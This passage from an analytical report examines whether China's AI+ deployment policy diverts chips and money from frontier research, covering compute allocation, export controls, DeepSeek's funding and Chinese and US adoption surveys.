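| 95% | 0.05 | 100-fold | 10 |

Allocation would matter as much as supply only if customers took 95% of the Chinese lab's compute. If the lab turned away every customer, it would have 1 unit for research, a fifth of the American lab's 5.

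How a lab divides its compute still matters. A lab that cut the share serving customers from 80% to 50% would have two and a half times as much compute for experiments, although that wouldn't bring it near its American competitors.

The calculation also treats supply and allocation as independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose the Chinese lab's customers need 0.8 units however many chips the lab has. Doubling its supply to 2 units would leave 1.2 for research, six times as much as before, and the customer share would fall from 80% to 40% without any change in priorities. In practice more chips would also attract more customers, as happened at OpenAI, so the effect would be smaller, but some of the factor of 2.5 is still a result of short supply.

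### Why customers take so much

Government policy, ordinary commerce and the chip shortage could each increase the share of computing power that a Chinese lab devotes to customers. Only the part of the increase due to policy would support the claim that China's deployment drive holds back AGI research.

Ordinary commercial demand explains much of the computing power that labs spend on customers. OpenAI, which has no government adoption target, spends about half its compute this way. The customers Lin described were also commercial, and some were foreign. They included phone makers and users in Pakistan who wanted a model that understood Urdu. The State Council had published the AI+ plan less than five months before he spoke, which left little time for it to create much of the demand on Alibaba's data centres, though officials had been promoting AI in industry for years.

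The shortage of chips probably explains most of the rest. Lin himself attributed the heavy burden of delivery to his team being "relatively constrained". He also said that American companies had told him how much their customers used AI for coding, and that demand on that scale had not yet appeared in China. If Chinese customers demand less but still take most of a lab's compute, the lab probably has little to begin with.

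Policy may matter more at other companies. Zhipu focuses on serving state customers, according to ChinaTalk. A ministry that buys a model to meet an AI+ target adds to the load on Zhipu's chips, but it also pays Zhipu. Lin, as an Alibaba employee speaking in public, would also have had good reason not to blame the government. But even if AI+ were the only reason for the difference between 50% and 80% in the example, it would account for the factor of 2.5 and none of the factor of 10.

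#### Different chips for training and inference

Customers and researchers compete less if they can use different chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Chinese chips are easier to use for inference than for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to train some.

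A lab with both Huawei and Nvidia chips could serve its users on the Huawei chips and keep the Nvidia chips for research. Extra customers would then take little computing power away from research, as long as Huawei could supply enough chips to serve them.

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these played a vital role in training its Kimi K3 model in mid-2026, according to reporting by The Information cited in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). Moonshot is only one company, but its case fits the view that Chinese labs are constrained by chips better than the view that they would simply use more chips to sign up more customers.

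If labs use foreign chips mainly for training and Chinese chips mainly for inference, losing the foreign chips would hurt research first, because labs would have to train on the chips that now serve their customers. The share of their computing power that goes to customers would rise even if Beijing withdrew AI+.

### Chip supply at the end of 2026

In late 2026, Chinese labs are losing access to foreign chips because of decisions by the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia.

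After Washington eased its policy on the H200, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the three months to 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). Kress gave no reason for the halt and Washington had approved the sales, so the halt can't be attributed to export controls.

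The Chinese government may be part of the reason. According to The New York Times, whose report Parekh also relays, it has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. This policy probably leaves Chinese labs with less compute for research. But its purpose is to build up China's chip industry, and it would hold back AI research even if China had no plan to put AI in every hospital and factory. It also slows deployment, since hospitals and factories need computing power to run AI models.

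Renting chips abroad has also become harder because of the American licence rule from November for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the rule's threshold as 12 million on the Commerce Department's measure of processing performance, which works out at roughly 760 H100s. A start-up could run small experiments below that limit but could not train a frontier model. Companies can't avoid the limit by splitting the work across several sites, because the department adds up the chips in data centres that work as a unit.

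Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The department now also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned companies. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. The South China Morning Post's October report forecast that Chinese companies would be renting 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027. That now looks much too high unless Washington grants licences freely.

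Smuggling has become harder since an American crackdown about a year ago, and Washington seems unlikely to reverse course. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for sales to China, returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November after 11 days away. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes growing political pressure in both countries. According to *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip* (2026), the incoming Democratic Congress will probably tighten the controls, against the wishes of the White House, which wants steady relations with Beijing.

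#### Huawei's limits

Huawei can't make up the difference soon. In 2026 it will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's main problem this year is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, but by then individual Nvidia chips will be even further ahead of Huawei's.

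Demand for AI chips in China already exceeds what Huawei can make, so in September the company postponed selling them globally (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, predicts that the shortage will worsen as models need more compute. It calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. Those chips would make far more frontier research possible, regardless of AI+ policy on adoption.

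Some Chinese companies are trying to train models on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked DeepSeek meeting, partly about Huawei's systems, and a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China leaves open whether Meituan's claim is plausible. If it is true, domestic chips can do serious training, and the distinction between chips for customers and chips for research will matter less.

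### How customers can help research

Serving customers uses computing power that could go to research, but customers can also help a lab's research by paying for chips, producing useful data and giving Chinese chipmakers a market.

Money is the most important of these in the United States. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity. A lab that grows in this way can give more compute to both its customers and its researchers.

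Revenue from customers does less to expand a lab's computing power in China. The country's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Yao said that Chinese businesses are less willing to pay. More importantly, a Chinese lab with money can't freely buy the chips it wants. If Moonshot doubled its revenue, it would still need an American licence for a large cluster in Indonesia. Export controls can therefore mean that a new customer uses up part of a fixed supply of chips instead of helping to pay for more.

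Customers can also show a lab what its models can't do. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the conference that after the company released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users complained that it couldn't build a working version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies*. According to Tang, Zhipu's researchers found that real programming raised problems the model's training hadn't covered. They collected many programming environments in which a computer could check the results and trained the model in them by trial and error, and its coding improved.

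Not every customer teaches a lab something like that. Yao said that people use consumer chatbots mostly as better search engines, and that the number of daily users often doesn't rise when a model becomes more intelligent. Programmers and businesses are more demanding. Much of what AI+ promotes, such as AI phones and household devices, would bring in users who teach labs less. Yao most values the data from watching Tencent's own engineers write and debug code, which Tencent can collect without a government adoption target or outside customers.

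Deployment also creates a market for Chinese chips. A hospital that runs its AI on Ascend chips helps pay for Huawei's next design, and its complaints help Huawei improve the software. This could matter a great deal to Chinese research in the 2030s, but it helps little now because Huawei lacks the memory to fill the orders it already has.

#### What scarcity teaches

Lin also saw an advantage in being short of chips. He said that rich labs waste them, and that the shortage forces poorer labs to design algorithms and computing systems that work well together. The Qwen team could not run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, he said, so it used one with 1.8 billion. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, reported that his company's Kimi Linear design ran six to ten times faster on long tasks.

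Such savings especially help a lab that uses most of its compute to serve customers. In the worked example, suppose both labs find a way to serve the same customers with half the compute. The Chinese lab then needs 0.4 units for them instead of 0.8, so its research compute triples from 0.2 to 0.6. The American lab needs 2.5 instead of 5, so its research compute rises from 5 to 7.5. The gap in research compute falls from 25-fold to 12.5-fold. This assumes that customers wouldn't use the service more if it became cheaper, but they very likely would.

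Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can close the gap, because rich labs can read about the methods that poor ones publish and run the large experiments that show which methods work at scale. It thinks that distillation, or training on the output of stronger American models, could cut a poor lab's compute needs several-fold. But according to Parekh, Anthropic and OpenAI have been policing distillation much more strictly since September.

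## What the heads of Chinese AI companies say and fund

Companies, not ministries, build China's best models, so if the AI+ drive were turning China away from AGI, the change should show in what founders and chief executives choose to build and fund. Their statements alone are weak evidence, because they are often speaking to investors, who may pay more for a stake in AGI than in a chatbot company. The sacrifices a company makes to pursue a goal are better evidence.

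### DeepSeek's leaked investor meeting

On 20 May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke online to prospective investors for nearly four hours. A transcript spread on Chinese social media in late July. DeepSeek has not authenticated it (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). The news site Huxiu (虎嗅) published the text with a warning that it came from speech-recognition software, did not separate the speakers and might contain wrong names and numbers.

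Two reports suggest that the substance of the leaked transcript is genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), published a month before the leak, cited a source who said Liang had told investors that DeepSeek wanted only to make models more intelligent. The general argument is therefore more trustworthy than any single figure in the transcript.

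Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main line of research towards AGI. In the text that 李 and 温 published, he calls products for consumers and businesses by-products of that work. He rules out video generation and 3D because he considers them off the main line. He also compares the commercial opportunities of the past two years to sesame seeds and says a watermelon is still to come.

Liang's priorities for business products also hardly match those of AI+, through which the State Council wants AI in clinics, farms and factories. He would put general-purpose agents first, starting with coding, and give agents for finance or medicine a lower priority, according to a partial translation in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy.

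Liang's route to AGI began with models learning to reason at length in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026. The next step is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience after its training ends. Liang expects such a model to be able to develop its own successor, and he expects AI to move into robots only after that. Zhipu's Zhang Peng and many Chinese scientists see robots as a way to reach AGI, whereas Liang expects them to come after it. In this respect, DeepSeek's plan is closer to those of American labs.

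#### Compute as the main gap

Liang attributed almost every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent and applications, to computing power. He said the largest model in the world uses about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese models use tens of billions. To train a model with 800 billion, DeepSeek would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, not counting the chips needed for other research. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford this even if it spent the entire 50 billion yuan it was then raising.

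The transcript's figures for DeepSeek's position are harder to accept. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the text, reports that the company is 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and a twentieth of the compute. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 87 times DeepSeek's reported 20,000. Either one of the transcript's numbers is wrong or Liang was making a different comparison, perhaps of the chips available for a single training run.

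Two of his other remarks suggest that compute is not the only constraint. He said that exploratory research needs ideas but very few chips. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, because good labels are expensive, and that this work was limited by time, not money or chips.

Liang didn't attribute the shortage to customers. He expected sales to businesses to grow quickly but thought demand would limit them before compute did. At Alibaba, by Lin Junyang's account, customers take most of the chips. The difference suggests that customers crowd out research less at DeepSeek.

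#### What DeepSeek does

DeepSeek's conduct mostly fits these words. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the company once considered closing its consumer products but kept them because the users were so loyal. Employees are supposed to spend no more than half their time on assigned projects and can spend the rest on research they choose. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters, as Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*.

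DeepSeek's pricing is a less clear case. The company sets prices so that a batch of equipment earns back its cost in ten months. Liang said that doubling prices would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue. He is therefore forgoing money that could buy chips for research. He said this restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI in the long run, but he also wants ordinary people to be able to afford its models. The choice favours diffusion, though there is no sign that a government target prompted it.

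The clearest influence of national policy is on hardware. Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk infers from the transcript that DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic chip industry, since Liang said DeepSeek could also "acquire some noncompliant chips". If so, DeepSeek is spending money and engineers' time on the national goal of independence from American chips, rather than on the adoption of AI in hospitals and factories.

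### Who pays for DeepSeek

Until June 2026 DeepSeek had never taken outside money. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had paid for it. DeepSeek then raised two rounds within months:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | June 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Amount | About 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) | Reportedly 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion) |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | About 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) |
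| Largest known investors | Liang (about 20 billion yuan), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (about 9.6% of the round each) |
| State-linked investors | National AI Industry Investment Fund | China Mobile (about 7.7%), China Telecom |

China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) gives the breakdown of the first round and also lists JD.com and NetEase as investors. The breakdown of the second round comes from company registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). DeepSeek hasn't disclosed the size of the second round, but the reported amount is plausible because the new investors' holding company owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, and 17.3% of 615.5 billion yuan is about 106 billion.

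Liang put the most money into the first round himself and kept control. The state did not lead the round, although Jiang reports that observers had expected the national chip fund to do so. The size of the national AI fund's stake is not public, but the contributions from Liang, Tencent and CATL left only about 15 billion yuan for the fund and all the other investors.

In the transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek has to think about survival because "the government won't give me a single cent". If he meant that no public body would put money into DeepSeek, that soon became untrue. ChinaTalk doesn't take the remark literally and thinks he probably wanted to assure investors that he would manage their money carefully.

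By the second round, state-linked money was substantial. China Mobile's share would be about 8 billion yuan, more than three times what the science ministry offered in all four calls of its AI megaproject. Counting only research grants as state support would leave this money out. But China Mobile is also a telecoms company with its own reasons to invest in a leading AI developer, so its purchase doesn't prove that Beijing has decided to fund AGI.

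The new shareholders could pull DeepSeek towards deployment. They include the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo, which could all put DeepSeek's models into their products. DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Liang has not yet had to choose between pure AGI research and satisfying the capital markets. He told investors that DeepSeek could do both, and that in the worst case it could support itself by selling access to its models.

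Liang has shown he is willing to annoy investors. Fan and Li (2026) write in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of his remarks. DeepSeek later raised more than it had sought before the pause, so he has less need to tell investors what they want to hear.

### Alibaba and Tencent

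Unlike DeepSeek, Alibaba has a large cloud business to supply. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, speaks openly about AGI and superintelligence beyond it. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has an interest in saying that the world will need vastly more of it, and his speeches need checking against the company's accounts.

Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan on data centres, chips and other equipment in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion ($7.5 billion) in the third, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). TechNode's *Alibaba's AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) reported that the company's net profit fell by 76% in the second quarter. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was negative 34.5 billion yuan, and Wu expects it to stay negative until the second half of 2028.

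In 2025, food delivery competed for Alibaba's money more than AI agents for factories did. Wang (王, 2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, recalls that Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on a food delivery war in the third quarter of that year. The company has since shifted its spending heavily towards AI, which suggests that it isn't losing interest in frontier AI.

It is unclear how much of this pays for frontier research. Alibaba's cloud division had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the third quarter, so many of the new chips must serve customers. Its division for AI research and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. Alibaba blamed the growing loss on investment in AI capabilities and the cost of answering users of its Qwen app, without separating the two. But it did release Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (Securities Times [证券时报], 2026).

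Alibaba may now cut its long-term plans for computing power. Wu explained to analysts in November that policies on computing power were changing around the world and that new export controls had made supply uncertain. He lowered the cloud division's growth target for the next year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. The shortage is therefore limiting both deployment and research. If officials had merely steered Alibaba from research to customers, its cloud forecast should have gone up.

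One response is to train on Chinese chips, which labs have mostly used for inference. Wang notes that Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

Tencent spent 65.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, even more than Alibaba. It also put roughly 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. Tencent has a business reason to invest, since closer ties with DeepSeek could help it keep up with Alibaba and other rivals. But it has also become, alongside CATL, the largest outside backer of a lab whose founder calls products a by-product.

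### Moonshot, Zhipu and self-improving AI

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the AGI-Next conference in January 2026 that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. He was quoting his company's own model, so the remark was partly an advertisement. Moonshot's decision to train its Kimi K3 model largely on rented foreign chips is better evidence that it wants to stay near the frontier.

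Zhipu combines research and deployment more closely. It serves state customers, but its founder, Tang Jie, also set out a 2026 programme of larger models, new architectures, memory and continual learning. Tang said that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, his laboratory paused work on knowledge graphs and a related kind of neural network, in which it was doing well internationally, to concentrate on large models. In the same talk, which ChinaTalk translated, he said that China's gap with the United States might be widening. Zhipu had recently listed its shares, and Tang probably would not have said this if he cared only about their price.

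Several of these companies also talk about AI that improves itself, in different senses:

- **DeepSeek:** Liang said that the first purpose of a new model is to help DeepSeek's own researchers build the next one faster, which he called the fastest route to AGI. AI can't yet do this work alone, he said, but is already very useful alongside people.
- **Alibaba:** Wu argues that AI cannot improve indefinitely by learning from what people have already written. In his view, it will have to learn from the physical world as well, and then upgrade its own training data and design.
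- **Zhipu:** Tang spoke of teaching machines to criticise themselves and to learn on their own. He presented this as a research aim, not as something Zhipu's models could already do.
- **MiniMax:** the company said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

According to Qian, MiniMax's Chinese peers see it as a purely commercial company with no ambition to build AGI. Qian nevertheless argues that it is attempting something close to recursive self-improvement. Moonshot and Zhipu are also investing heavily in coding agents. A company that only wants to sell such agents has good reason to use them itself, which may speed up its research.

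But the 80% figure doesn't show how much faster MiniMax's research has become. AI may write most of the routine code while people still decide what to test and wait for chips to test it on. No outside evaluator has done for a Chinese lab what METR did at Anthropic, so these statements are so far evidence only of what the companies intend.

Wu's version, like the wider case for embodied AI, would make deployment part of the research. This theory suits his company's business of selling cloud services to factories and shops, and Qian notes that nobody has yet put it into practice. Liang's plan doesn't depend on the theory, because his researchers can be the first users of a new model.

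### Companies that chose applications

Not every Chinese developer has kept pursuing AGI. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and turned to business software, much of it built on other companies' models. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and urged developers to focus less on competing models and more on applications. Baidu has continued to release its own models.

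Both men took these positions before the State Council set out AI+ in detail in August 2025. Training large models was expensive, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba gave smaller companies a cheap alternative. Policy may have made 01.AI's decision easier, but the commercial reasons were sufficient without it.

Liang thinks more companies should make the same choice. He told investors that China had far too many developers of general models, which were splitting scarce resources to do much the same work, while the United States had perhaps three. He expected three or four Chinese competitors to survive. If he is right, 01.AI's turn to applications doesn't reduce China's frontier research by much, and could help it if the company's engineers and chips move to stronger labs.

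Some influential figures do reject the pursuit of AGI outright. Qian cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says that China applies AI to practical problems while Americans search for answers to philosophical ones. But Huawei contributes to frontier research mainly through its chips, which DeepSeek can use to pursue AGI regardless of Ren's views.

### Why private investment figures mislead

Venture investment in Chinese AI companies fell sharply between 2021 and 2024, which made it harder for start-ups to fund years of research before earning revenue. Investment has recovered strongly in 2026 for a few labs. In June investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both trade in Hong Kong, were worth $95 billion and $17.7 billion. High valuations let these companies raise more money when they sell new shares.

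The United States still leads by a wide margin in private AI investment, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. Such comparisons understate Chinese spending because they mainly count money that investors put into private companies. DeepSeek had raised no money from outside investors when it shook stock markets worldwide in January 2025, because High-Flyer funded it. The comparisons can also miss some state money and the tens of billions of yuan that Alibaba and Tencent spend on equipment each quarter, which is not venture investment.

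Including equipment spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because American companies also spend heavily on equipment. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 115.6 billion yuan ($17 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace they would spend about $69 billion in a year, a twelfth of the $828 billion that the five American companies could spend in 2026. The Chinese figure would be higher if it included ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. But both countries' totals include equipment for cloud customers, so they are a better measure of the two industries' size than of effort on AGI.

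### Caution as a rival explanation

At AGI-Next, Tencent's Yao Shunyu described a cautious preference in China for proven problems. He blamed it on the economy, the business environment and culture, and thought it mattered more than the difficulty of making advanced chips or of selling software to Chinese firms. This preference would explain China's position even without AI+ or a shortage of chips.

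Lin Junyang made a similar point about investors. He said that wealthy Americans put money into early electric cars even though the roofs leaked and some accidents were fatal, while wealthy Chinese would have preferred something safe.

This explanation fits the timing better than policy does. According to The Star's *Who is the founder of the AI startup DeepSeek?* (2025), when Chinese technologists debated why the country's largest investors and technology firms had failed to anticipate generative AI, many blamed an obsession with quick returns. The AI+ policy was first named in 2024, so it can't explain why no Chinese company released a product like ChatGPT in 2022.

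The investment in DeepSeek also fits Yao's account. Liang, whose fortune came from trading, paid for the uncertain early years, and outside investors put in some $20 billion only after DeepSeek had proved what it could do.

A cautious research culture is hard to distinguish from caution caused by a shortage of chips. Suppose each long-shot experiment has a 5% chance of success. A lab with enough chips for 100 experiments is almost certain to have at least one success. A lab with enough for five has only a 23% chance, so its managers would be sensible to copy a method that already works. Someone inside the lab could attribute their caution to culture, but it might disappear if the lab had more chips.

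Liang said that American labs have an advantage in talent because they have the compute to run more experiments, which supports the view that compute scarcity comes first. But he also said that exploratory research needs few chips. If that is true, the shortage doesn't explain why some labs avoid such research, and Yao is right to look for another reason.

Caution probably has more effect on who invents new methods, while compute has more effect on who can build the largest models. Policy could still reinforce caution, because officials who reward a visible deployment in a hospital give a lab's managers one more reason to avoid a five-year project that may fail. But in 2026, after AI+ had begun, Tang and Liang both prioritized continual learning, which Yao had named as one of the uncertain problems that Chinese researchers avoid.

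### Committed, but as followers

Many AI governance researchers in China believe that only DeepSeek, and perhaps now Zhipu, is really pursuing AGI, according to Qian. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, disagrees. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believe. He cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and other labs' talk of self-improvement on investor calls.

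Those calls are the weakest part of his evidence, since companies hold them to impress shareholders. Zhang Peng likewise described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before Zhipu went public. The evidence for Liang is stronger, because he said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that AGI was the next hard problem he wanted to work on, three years before he had outside investors to persuade, and he later put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek. Most of the other companies would build much the same models and give much the same speeches whether their motives were commercial or scientific.

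Chorzempa also said that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, companies that reproduce advances soon after others make them. They expect to benefit from American work on the difficult problems of keeping AI safe and under human control. A fast follower can sincerely want AGI and still leave the riskiest research to others, so Chorzempa and Yao can both be right. Such a company would look less ambitious than OpenAI even if the government had never asked it to help deploy AI across the economy.

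## How far AI has spread in the Chinese and American economies

AI+ can divert chips, money or engineers from frontier research only if it causes deployment that wouldn't have happened otherwise. AI use has grown very fast in China, but it has also grown fast in the United States, which has no national adoption target. China has a clear lead in industrial robots, the United States probably leads in using AI for office work, and consumers in the two countries seem to use AI at similar rates. The figures therefore don't support the common belief that China is ahead in AI use overall.

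### Chinese users and tokens

China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The number comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, which put the uptake rate above 50%. That rate must be a share of the whole population, including children, since 700 million is half of China's 1.4 billion people. 王 (2026) describes the total as an estimate in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*.

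A count of users doesn't distinguish someone who once asked a chatbot a question from a programmer who works with an agent all day. Most Chinese users do fairly simple things. In the same study, 76% said they used generative AI to get answers, 48% to process images or videos and 38% to process text, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

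Chinese officials also publish how many tokens AI models process each day. Tokens are the pieces of text, often only a few characters long, that a model reads and writes. The National Data Administration counted 100 billion a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026). TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported that the daily total passed 500 trillion in June.

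For 700 million users, 500 trillion tokens a day is more than 700,000 per person, or several novels' worth, so most of this volume can't come from people chatting. Agents account for much of it because they repeatedly search for information, reread their instructions and check results. Their use may also explain why the total more than tripled between March and June, although officials may have started counting more kinds of use. Xinhua was still reporting 140 trillion in August.

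Token counts are a better measure than user counts of how much deployment competes with research, because processing tokens takes up chips. Zhou Zhifeng of the venture firm Qiming said that coding and agents use tokens on a different scale from chat, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). Companies would pay for coding agents even without AI+, so much of the most chip-intensive deployment probably doesn't depend on the policy.

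### What American surveys count

The US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI, and about 20,000 answer. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Other American figures are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared the Census survey with two others from late 2025, one of individuals and one of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, recalculated the bureau's results to give large employers more weight. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) used payment data, apparently from customers of the corporate-card company Ramp.

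| Source | Who or what the figure covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen: Census survey | Firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18%, December 2025 |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*: Census survey | Firms, weighted by number of employees | AI in a business function | 32%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Allen: Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI at work | 41%, November 2025 |
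| Allen: Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by number of employees; executives answer | The firm has adopted AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| FRED Blog | Businesses in the payment data | Paying for an AI product | Over 50%, September 2026 |

Within about three months, researchers put American adoption at 18%, 32%, 41% and 78%, and all four figures could be right. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If they all used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% if each firm counted equally but 56% if firms were weighted by employment.

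Allen thinks that differences in who was sampled and how firms were weighted explain most of the gap between the surveys. When the Census Bureau reweighted its own results, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%, which suggests that weighting matters less than Allen thinks. Allen's other explanations must therefore matter a good deal. Executives may know about uses of AI that the person filling in a government form does not, or may feel pressure to say that their company uses it.

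The measured adoption rate also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and slightly under 10% of firms said yes that September. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the rate rose to about 17%. On 19 October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Future changes in the figures may therefore partly reflect confusion about the new term.

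China's 90% target can't be compared directly with the US Census figure of 24.6%. The Census figure is the measured share of firms that use AI, whereas the Chinese one is a goal for the uptake of smart devices and agents, with no definition of what it is a percentage of. An American with an AI phone who works for a firm that doesn't use AI might count towards a target like China's but not towards the Census figure.

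### A measure that covers both countries

Microsoft estimates AI use in many countries from activity on more than a billion Windows devices, adjusting for people who use other devices. It estimated that 26.3% of working-age adults in the United States and 15.4% in China used AI, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the American figure had risen to 33.0%, 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

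Microsoft's figure for China, 15.4%, is probably much too low. China has nearly a billion people of working age, so 15.4% is about 150 million, less than a quarter of the official count for June 2026. Growth since Microsoft's older figure is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China. Someone who uses Alibaba's Qwen app only on a phone would also not appear in data from Windows computers. Microsoft's measure is therefore weak evidence that Americans use AI more than Chinese people do, though it shows the United States is far from leading the world in adoption.

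### Installed but little used

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese state-owned companies and local governments rushed to install its models. Sheehan cites a description from the newsletter ChinAI a few months later, which called the results "shallow, narrow, and slow". That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it predates the detailed AI+ plan. It is plausible, though, because a city office can download an open-weight model, put it on a server and announce that it has adopted AI without changing how it handles permits.

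AI is even harder to deploy in hospitals. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, points out that a hospital needs months or years of work to fit a model to its medical procedures, its existing computer systems and the regulations, so installing a chatbot isn't enough to make health care AI-enabled.

Even a failed deployment policy could take chips away from research, since a server ties up chips whether or not anyone uses it. The loss is probably small here, because a city office needs only a few chips to run a model for its staff.

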